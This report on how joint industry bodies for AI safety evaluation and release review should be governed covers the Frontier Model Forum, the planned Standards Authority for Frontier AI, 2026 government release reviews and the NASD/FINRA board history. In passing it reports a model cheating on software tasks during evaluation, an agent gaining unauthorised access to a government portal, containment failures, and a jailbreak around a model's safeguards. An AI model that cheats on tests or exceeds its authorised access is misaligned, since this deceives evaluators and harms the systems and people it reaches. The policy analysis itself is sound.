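# How joint industry bodies for AI safety evaluation and release review should be governed

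## What is a joint industry body for AI safety, and why would rivals form one?

A joint industry body for AI safety (a "joint body") is an organisation that competing AI developers set up to do safety work together. Its members are frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies create the joint body and usually pay for it, which distinguishes it from a government regulator. If it also sets rules for its members and enforces them, it is a self-regulatory organisation, like FINRA, the private regulator of American brokerage firms.

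OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The three companies and Microsoft had already set up a lighter group for research and shared practice, which they announced in *Frontier Model Forum* (Google).

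### Evaluations and release reviews

A safety evaluation tests a model for capabilities or tendencies relevant to serious harm. Evaluators typically put questions or scenarios to a model and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of June 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR caught the model cheating on software tasks at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. The finding may not hold in other settings, and it leaves open what OpenAI should do about it.

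A release review examines a model and its safeguards before release and ends in a verdict or recommendation. The US government also reviewed GPT-5.6 in this way. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI previewed the model to officials for about a month, then opened it on June 26 to around 20 government-approved companies. The White House cleared the wider launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) dates that launch to July 9.

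A reviewer needs evaluations as evidence, and also a standard for how much cheating is too much. The reviewer can still make a wrongful clearance, approving a model that is too dangerous to release, or a wrongful block, holding back one that is safe enough.

### Six tasks, from the lightest to the heaviest

A joint body could have a much more limited role than reviewing releases. How much governance it needs depends on what each of its tasks lets one company do to another.

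Circulating incident reports is the lightest task. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out a usable definition that three US agencies supplied in October 2026. In a control incident, AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. A near-miss falls short of that but carries a foreseeable risk of it. The agencies asked companies to share reports of both with the government voluntarily, and a joint body would arrange similar sharing among the companies. A member that reads a rival's report learns where the rival's controls fail and could tell a customer or a journalist. Confidentiality rules and a trustworthy secretariat, the permanent staff who run the body between board meetings, would probably contain most of that risk.

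Whoever writes a common test chooses what counts as failure, which gives them more power than it may seem. Anthropic is drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The draft in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others can obtain the technique. Weighting these criteria differently could make a different company's model look worst. The choice of weights matters little until someone has to act on the score, but it matters a great deal if a government or a large customer makes a good score a condition of access.

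The next task is accrediting third-party evaluators, meaning organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety practices. These evaluators can get much less time than they need. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biology capabilities, got four business days to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after agreeing on five. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. A joint body could make 20 business days a condition of accreditation, which would strengthen the evaluators' position but add weeks to a release schedule. A company that wanted to slow a faster rival would therefore have as much reason to vote for the rule as one that worried about bioweapons.

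If the body tests models itself, its staff learn what a competitor's unreleased models can do and roughly when they will ship. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has proposed going further and having competing labs test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A test result can do serious damage even when the tester has no say over the release. In June 2026, a report by Amazon researchers on a weakness in one Anthropic model led to a government order that took the model off the market for more than two weeks.

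In release review, a negative verdict directly delays a company's product. The company then loses customers to its closest competitor, which may well have a vote in the review.

Coordinating a slowdown is the most demanding task. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Fladgate lists the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind among those who endorsed the call. A body that organised this would set how fast a whole industry improves its products. Cartels do something similar, which is why Amodei also asked for a narrow waiver from competition law.

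A joint body's role can grow over time. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight that would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become mandatory rules for market access, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Governance designed for voluntary reviews may therefore end up being used for mandatory rules.

### Racing pressure

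Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model nearly ready, and each can test it fully or rush it out. The customers are worth 10 in total. If both make the same choice, they split the customers evenly. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each rushed release also risks an accident, at an expected cost of 2 to each company, because public anger and new rules would affect both. These numbers are invented to illustrate the pressure to rush.

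| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 6 |
| A rushes | A 6, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A does better by rushing whether B tests fully (6 against 5) or rushes (1 against 0). B reasons in the same way, so both rush and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on *g*, the value of the customers that a company takes from its rival if it alone rushes (3 here), and *c*, the accident cost that one rushed release imposes on each company (2 here). Against a careful rival, A earns 5 + *g* − *c* by rushing and 5 by testing. Against a rushing rival, A earns 5 − 2*c* by rushing and 5 − *g* − *c* by testing. In both cases, A earns more by rushing exactly when *g* is greater than *c*.

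Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in September that labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, Fladgate reports. This in effect means that *c* is larger. If he is right, there is no dilemma and this reason for a joint body disappears. There is some evidence against him. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release, which is roughly what one would expect from companies that feel the pressure of a race. This evidence is thin, though, because a company might also give short notice if it thinks outside tests add little.

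A joint body could penalize rushing. Any penalty above *g* − *c*, which is 1 in the example, would make testing the better choice whatever the rival does.

A joint body could also help without penalties, because developers release models again and again. Suppose each of two companies tests fully until it sees the other rush, then rushes in every later round. Let *d* be the weight that a company gives to the next round relative to the present one. Rushing first gains a company 1 now and loses it 4 in every later round, so caution is worthwhile when 4*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, or when *d* is at least 0.2. If the rival needs two rounds to notice, the company that rushes first gains twice and the threshold rises to about 0.45. Shared inspection shortens that delay, so it may make caution easier to sustain.

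The model leaves out other developers and the public. A third developer that stays outside the arrangement can win the customers that A and B lose by waiting. The payoffs also count only the companies' own gains and losses, so a bargain that suits A and B may not suit the public.

### The government interventions of summer 2026

Racing pressure is a general reason for rivals to form a joint body. The companies also had a more immediate reason, because the US government had begun to review releases case by case.

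On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The order expressly disclaims authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

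On June 12 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two models it had released on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

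The two sides disagree about how bad the underlying problem was. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic maintains that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its own older and weaker ones. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a different account, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A release review would have had to settle this disagreement, but the industry had no agreed measure of severity.

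Anthropic then trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. In late June, the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

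By then OpenAI also faced restrictions. Two White House offices had raised concerns about GPT-5.6, and the administration wanted to approve the model's first customers one by one, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI complied, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to such a process as a "long-term default" and said it was working with officials towards a "repeatable process". Critics quoted in Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) described an informal licensing regime and warned that officials could favour one company over another because there were no published criteria and no appeal.

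The White House finalised a framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question. The government's own testing centre had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

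A joint body could offer the written criteria, timetable and route of appeal that the companies lacked in June. It could not promise predictability on its own, because a government that distrusts its verdicts could still issue another directive. The founders seem to know this. Anthropic wrote that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Stan reports that the three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, and turned to a private one after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

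### A shared reputation and repeated tests

One company's accident can also lead to rules for all of them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. On November 10 the Australian government released the recommendations of its review of the incident and announced mandatory protections for every frontier developer operating in the country, with a new regulator to enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government may have been responding to a problem shared by several companies rather than to OpenAI's accident alone, since Google, Anthropic and Meta had confirmed containment failures of their own by then. Still, each company has reason to care how carefully its rivals work, and also to keep their accidents quiet if news of one hurts them all.

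A more mundane motive is to avoid duplicated testing. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. Australia's plan would add a duty to allow independent evaluations. The White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their newest models back from the British institute until American testers have finished, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Some of the overlapping tests therefore now have to run one after another.

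A joint body could run the common part of the testing once and share the results. How much that would save depends on whether governments accept the results. Some repetition is worth keeping because a later tester can find what earlier ones missed, as Amazon did when it found a way around Fable 5's safeguards after all those other testers had examined the model.

### Why outsiders distrust the idea

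Companies that review one another's models can go easy on each other. A member that votes on a rival's model will soon submit its own, so it has reason to be lenient, both to earn goodwill and to avoid retaliation. Repeated dealings between rivals can sustain this leniency just as well as they can sustain caution.

Members can also set requirements that are hard for outsiders to meet. According to Axios, the largest developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging".

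It is often hard to tell a safety rule from a self-serving one, even after reading it closely. The first criterion on the draft jailbreak scale measures how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools. That is sensible and may well be correct, but Anthropic was helping to write the criterion when it had just lost more than two weeks of access to its best model. The company had contested the June order on the same ground, and if its account is right, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored low on this criterion.

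A body is captured when it serves those it oversees rather than the public. Capture could lead a joint industry body to wrongly clear members' models and also wrongly block outsiders' models. The obvious remedies for one error make the other more likely. For example, requiring more votes to clear a model makes it harder for members to approve an ally's model without proper scrutiny, but easier for a hostile minority to block a rival's.

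Most of the design questions come out of this. A joint body has to decide who should sit on its board, when the people who understand the models best tend to work for the companies with the most at stake, and who should fund it if members' money buys influence. It has to decide how much control the chair has over the agenda, and whether and how often the post should pass from one rival to the next. It also needs rules for how a review runs from submission to verdict, how many votes clear a model, and who must stand aside. Two further questions are what would hold a member to a verdict it dislikes if it can leave, and what evidence would give the public, and a government that can overrule the body, good reason to believe a clearance.

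## Which joint bodies exist or are planned among AI developers?

AI developers have one standing joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which has operated since 2023 but cannot hold back a model's release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning another body that might be able to do more, but they have not published its rules.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In July 2026, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

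The founders of the Frontier Model Forum chose Chris Meserole as its first executive director in October 2023 and set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million to promote research (*Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*). On the day of the announcement, the Forum also released its first technical update, on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Much of its work since then has similarly involved comparing how companies test their models and publishing what they agree on.

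Member companies fund the Forum and sit on its board. This matters little while the Forum only publishes shared practice, because a self-interested board can at worst produce a bland report. The arrangement would be much harder to defend if a company's ability to sell a model depended on the Forum's reports.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. Members can use it to tell one another about flaws in a model or its safeguards, threats to their systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This is close to the incident reporting described earlier as the lightest task.

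The Forum has no power to delay a release, penalise a member or settle a disagreement between members. Amazon and Anthropic were both members when Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5. Such a flaw seems to fall within the agreement, but it is not publicly known whether the warning went through the Forum. Even if it did, the Forum had no authority to rule on how severe the flaw was.

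### The 2025 cross-tests and other joint work

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models without setting up a joint organisation. Each company used its own tests, and both published their results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that the tests could run.

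Both companies reported frank results, including some that favored the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better overall. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for invented facts, while its own o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more errors.

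The exercise is only weak evidence about how rivals would behave in a release review. Every model in it was already on sale, so a bad result could embarrass a competitor but not delay its product. Each company also picked its own tests, and nobody had to reach a verdict from the results.

Access to the models was also voluntary. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but had promised to keep access open for safety evaluations. A joint body that tests models would do better to make access a condition of membership, so that it does not depend on one company's goodwill.

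Some joint work involves groups other than the developers. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that writes benchmarks, released the safety benchmark AILuminate in December 2024. It grades a chatbot's responses to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm, and MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train a model to pass them. The AI Evaluator Forum, an alliance of outside evaluators, produced AEF-1, the standard on evaluation time mentioned earlier. Although both groups can write good tests, they cannot make a developer act on the results.

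### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a much stronger institution in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that the United States should establish a standards body with federal oversight, modeled on FINRA, the brokerage regulator. He proposed that industry provide most of the funding because the body would have to compete for scarce technical staff and pay for large-scale computing. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

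The body would first choose benchmarks and set a threshold on them. A model above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage Frontier Labs to adopt good practices, such as vetting key personnel and publishing technical details of their models. Frontier Labs would also voluntarily submit new models before release, and the body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test them in areas relevant to national security. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception, among other things.

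Hassabis expects the developers to help write the first tests. He proposes that the body later build up the staff to write its own tests and keep them hidden from developers. This prevents overfitting, where a model does well on a known test without being any safer. Once the process had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the danger were serious enough. One organisation would therefore handle nearly all the tasks described earlier.

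It is less clear who would control it. Hassabis writes that the board "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but two independent members on a board of fifteen would satisfy that wording. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, which draws on an interview with him, describes a majority-independent board with experts, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Axios may well have the fuller account of what he wants, but the difference is large, because a majority of independent members could outvote all the companies if they agreed with one another. Hassabis's essay does not specify who would appoint the independent members, who would chair the board, which agency would oversee it or how it would vote.

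The threshold matters as much as the board because it determines which developers must go through a review. Startups and academic groups below it would be exempt. A company that wanted to burden a new competitor could argue for a lower threshold, and it might sincerely believe its argument, since a smaller developer's model may be dangerous too. Hassabis told Axios that the frontier label would be a "prestige kind of asset", which would give developers a reason to want it. That seems plausible while reviews are voluntary. Once a failed review keeps a model off the market, a developer near the threshold might prefer its model to score just below it.

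Hassabis wants the rules to apply to frontier models from any country, but TechCentral also points out that he does not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. Requiring models to pass before they can be sold in the US would put pressure on companies that want to sell there, but it would do less about open models that anyone can download from abroad.

Hassabis said he wanted the body running before the end of the year. Within a day, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the plan in general terms, TechCentral reported. Musk called it a good starting point for discussions. None of the three committed his company to a board seat, a budget or a rule it might dislike.

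### Amodei's preference for a government agency

Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports mandatory testing but wants the government to have the power to enforce it. In June 2026 he argued for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with statutory authority to block unsafe models. According to Axios, the two men differ mainly over who should hold the authority.

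A private board that depends on its members' money may hesitate to fail a member's model. A public agency is more independent, but it may lack the staff and computing power to judge a model well. The small budget of the US government's testing centre is some evidence for Hassabis's side, but Congress could fund an agency properly, or charge developers a fee without giving them seats on the agency's board.

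In September, Amodei (2026) also called for coordination among the companies themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Anthropic cannot take this step without its rivals and, for some forms of coordination, government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

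Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, which cites people familiar with the matter. Amodei evidently still wanted legislation too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a possible law. It would require companies to assess risks before they train or internally deploy advanced models, and would give government the authority to block models that independent testing finds unsafe, as summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. It might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

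Under such a law, a joint body could still write the technical standards and accredit the testers, while an agency decided what happened to a model that failed. The body would then not have to make the decision in which its members' commercial interests are most directly opposed. But a bad standard could carry the force of law, so outsiders would still have reason to care who wrote it.

Some of Amodei's peers think his proposal goes too far, while others think it doesn't go far enough. Common Dreams reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. On that view, neither a standards body nor an agency that reviews releases would be enough.

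### Why the federal plan stalled

The White House considered a public-private body for AI and drafted an executive order. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. In Stan's account, mentioned earlier, the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. These accounts could both be true, since the two executives may have persuaded officials or made it easier for those already opposed to reject the plan.

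Huang disputes the danger itself. In September he said that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science", The Straits Times reported. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would slow down, so he has a commercial interest, though he could still be right. Zuckerberg's view that developers already have good reasons to be careful is an argument more against new rules than against cooperation, and Meta is a member of the Frontier Model Forum.

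Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who writes them and who gets to take part. Better governance, such as giving smaller developers a real say in the threshold, might satisfy Gomez but would not satisfy Huang, who considers the danger imaginary.

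李 reports that after the draft order stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before government took any further part. If so, calling the planned body purely private is a little misleading. The three companies may be drafting standards that officials later adopt for everyone, which makes Gomez's question more pressing.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

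The three companies want to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That September 24 report relies on unnamed sources, and most later accounts repeat it. Stan noted that her outlet had not independently verified the report. OpenAI has confirmed on the record that the general project exists and that it originated in Hassabis's proposal, but has not confirmed the details that follow.

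A working group is designing SAFA. As 李 describes the plan, the body would support third-party testing before deployment, certify independent auditors, and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments.

These functions are more limited than the ones in Hassabis's proposal. The reported list does not include issuing verdicts on releases or coordinating a slowdown. SAFA could still gain considerable influence if customers or officials came to expect a report from a certified auditor.

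The working group has not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, already does some of this testing. Some members think CAISI's resources may fall short as models become more complex, and would have SAFA run additional tests. The division of work between the two organisations is unsettled. If SAFA ran its own tests, it would need much stricter confidentiality rules than a body that only certifies auditors.

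The group has also discussed candidates for chief executive and chair. 李 lists four:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump administration
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist

The group had not formally approached some of the people under discussion, and it is unclear whether all of them are still in contention. Three of the four have served in government, under presidents of both parties. This suggests the founders care about access to Washington and surviving a change of administration, though four names are weak evidence. A venture capitalist might own shares in AI companies, and would have to sell or disclose them before anyone could treat him as independent.

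The possible scientific advisers have more direct ties to the work. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, which evaluates the founders' models and might one day seek certification from SAFA. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both know the subject very well, and few people with their expertise have no such ties. An adviser needs less independence than a voting director, but SAFA would still need recusal rules for advisers. For example, if Christiano advised on an OpenAI model, people would probably question the result.

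Membership is also unsettled. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports that the first round is not expected to include Meta or many open-source developers, though they could come under the standards later if their models become capable enough. That would spare them some early burdens, but they could have no say while the founders write standards that eventually apply to them. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA will become a barrier to entry for this reason.

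According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such an organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions to respond to worries about risk. The Forum's record partly supports this doubt. A second body that also lacked authority would add little, beyond certification, to what the Forum already does.

None of the three companies had publicly confirmed a launch by early December 2026. They have not published how long SAFA's chair would serve, who would choose the chair, how many board seats members would have, or what the voting rule would be. Stan reports that SAFA's enforcement powers have yet to be set out. These terms would be easier to settle before the first contested case, because once that case arises, each company will know which rule favours its own model.

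### What the White House Accord commits companies to

Six companies made a broader but looser commitment on September 29, 2026, when their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It asks each company for four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

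1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from gaining access to technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that problems are fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
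4. An independent committee of the company's own board that receives the auditors' reports and oversees the process.

Each of the four operates inside or around a single company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass an audit while meeting quite different standards. The only joint work in the accord is the signatories' agreement to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord provides no chair, secretariat or decision rule for these meetings.

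The accord's signatories include companies that are not planning SAFA, among them the two whose chief executives opposed federal oversight. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Reported founder of SAFA | Signed the accord |
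|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |

Only three companies appear in every column. SAFA's founders could use the accord's regular meetings to win over Meta, xAI and Nvidia, but they would have to approach Microsoft and Amazon separately. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards.

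The signatories met administration officials on December 3 and accepted some deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to set minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31. None of these deadlines applies to the common standards.

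Certifying auditors is one of SAFA's main planned functions, but the companies are due to hire theirs by the end of December, when SAFA may not yet exist. Each company will probably have to decide for itself what makes an auditor independent. If SAFA later adopts a stricter definition, auditors its founders have already hired may not qualify.

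## Who should sit on the board, and who should pay?

A joint body's board hires the chief executive, approves the budget and adopts the rules. The founders could fill its seats with their own people, outsiders or a mixture.

A board made up only of member companies' employees knows the most about frontier models. Its directors have seen unreleased systems, know which tests are easy to game, and can commit their companies on the spot. But they answer to those companies. Even without intending to harm the public, they can fail it by agreeing that a problem isn't urgent when leaving it unsolved suits all of their companies.

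On a mixed board with an independent majority, company representatives still explain the technology, but the independent directors can outvote them. The independent directors answer to whoever appoints and reappoints them, so if the companies control those appointments, the majority may not be independent in practice. Independent directors may also share the industry's outlook after long careers in it, or rely on the company representatives to tell them what a test result means.

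On a fully independent board, no employee of a member company has a vote. The board can draw on academics, former officials and safety researchers. It answers to a government, a foundation or, if it fills its own vacancies, no outside body. This kind of board is the hardest for companies to capture through votes, but its members may know too little to judge tests and results well. They could keep requiring a test that no longer measures anything, or block a safe model because they misread a result. Companies might also leave a voluntary body if they have no say in it.

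### How the NASD lost its member majority

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), is a well-documented example of a member-controlled board that failed. The NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the firms that traded on it. Its by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority of the board's votes. Market makers, which stand ready to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, held most of the seats on its important committees.

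The market maker earns the gap between the two prices, and the investor pays it. Shares then traded in eighths of a dollar, but market makers quoted many of them only in even eighths, which are quarters, so the gap on those shares was at least 25 cents when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at once therefore lost at least $250 instead of $125. Market makers who offered a narrower gap sometimes faced harassment, or others refused to trade with them.

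The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, investigated and published its findings in 1996. By 1990, the NASD knew of facts pointing to this pricing convention. In June 1992, one of its senior executives described the convention and the peer pressure behind it in a memo to management, but the NASD did not investigate. When two economists published evidence of the pattern in 1994, the NASD denied it and sponsored research to discredit them.

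Members also had too much control over discipline. Staff needed approval from a committee of members before they could bring a case. The NASD pursued firms that used an automated system for small orders, which market makers disliked, but was lenient with market makers who refused to honour their quoted prices. From 1991 to 1994, it brought six formal cases over such refusals against the group that included the largest firms. It brought 13 in 1995, when the SEC was already investigating.

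The Justice Department had found no evidence of an express agreement among all the market makers, though people often describe the affair as collusion. The SEC wrote that it did not need such an agreement to conclude that the convention harmed investors. AI developers could also drift into lenient tests without an express agreement, and a rule against collusion would not stop them.

Reform began before the SEC reported. In September 1995, a review committee appointed by the NASD and led by former senator Warren Rudman called for a public majority on the NASD's board. Big brokerages dominated the 26-member board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Mildly Critical of NASD, Calls for Changes* (1995). The NASD gave non-industry members a majority in early 1996. Its settlement with the SEC added professional hearing officers, an internal audit team, and protection for staff from members'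 commercial interests. It also ended the member committees' power to veto cases. An AI body would need similar limits on its committees' power, because an independent board can do little if a committee of company engineers decides which test results reach it.

### How FINRA divides its seats

The NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA. FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation* require more public governors (directors) than industry governors. The current board has 22 to 25 members, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026).

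| Governors | Seats | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms (1 to 150 registered staff) | 3 | Small firms elect them |
| Mid-size firms (151 to 499) | 1 | Mid-size firms elect them |
| Large firms (500 or more) | 3 | Large firms elect them |
| Other industry: a stock-exchange floor firm, an independent dealer or insurance affiliate, and an investment-company affiliate | 3 | The board appoints them |
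| Public | 11 to 14 | The board appoints them |
| Chief executive | 1 | The board elects them |

In April 2026 FINRA had 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones, and each group gets three seats on the board. The equal split prevents either group from taking over the board, whether through the small firms' greater numbers or the large firms' greater volume of business.

A nominating committee proposes candidates for the elected seats and recommends people for the appointed ones. It must have at least as many public governors as industry members. Someone the committee does not nominate can get on the ballot with petitions from 3% of the firms in the relevant size class, which in 2026 meant five large firms or 86 small ones.

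Governors serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats come up each year. They generally serve no more than two terms in a row. At least half of the public governors must attend for the board to meet, which stops the industry governors from deciding matters while the public governors are absent.

The public governors have little or no majority. On a board of 22, there are 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive, so the public governors hold exactly half the votes. On a board of 23 they hold 12, but if one of them sides with the industry governors and the chief executive, the remaining public governors lose 12 to 11. An AI body that wants a working independent majority should have more independent directors than all other directors combined, with enough extra to allow for absences.

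FINRA's elections would not work well for a body with three founders. If each founder has a seat, candidates have nobody to run against, and each company in effect appoints its own director.

### The criticisms of FINRA

Stoltmann and Edwards report in *FINRA Governance Review* that many of FINRA's public governors had long careers on Wall Street before joining the board. Their main example is William Heyman, who chaired the board in 2017 while holding a public seat. He was chief investment officer of the insurer Travelers and a director of a bank that owned a FINRA member firm. The NASD had first classified him as an industry governor and later reclassified him as public, although his employer had not changed. By their count, he had served about 14 years despite the limit of two consecutive terms.

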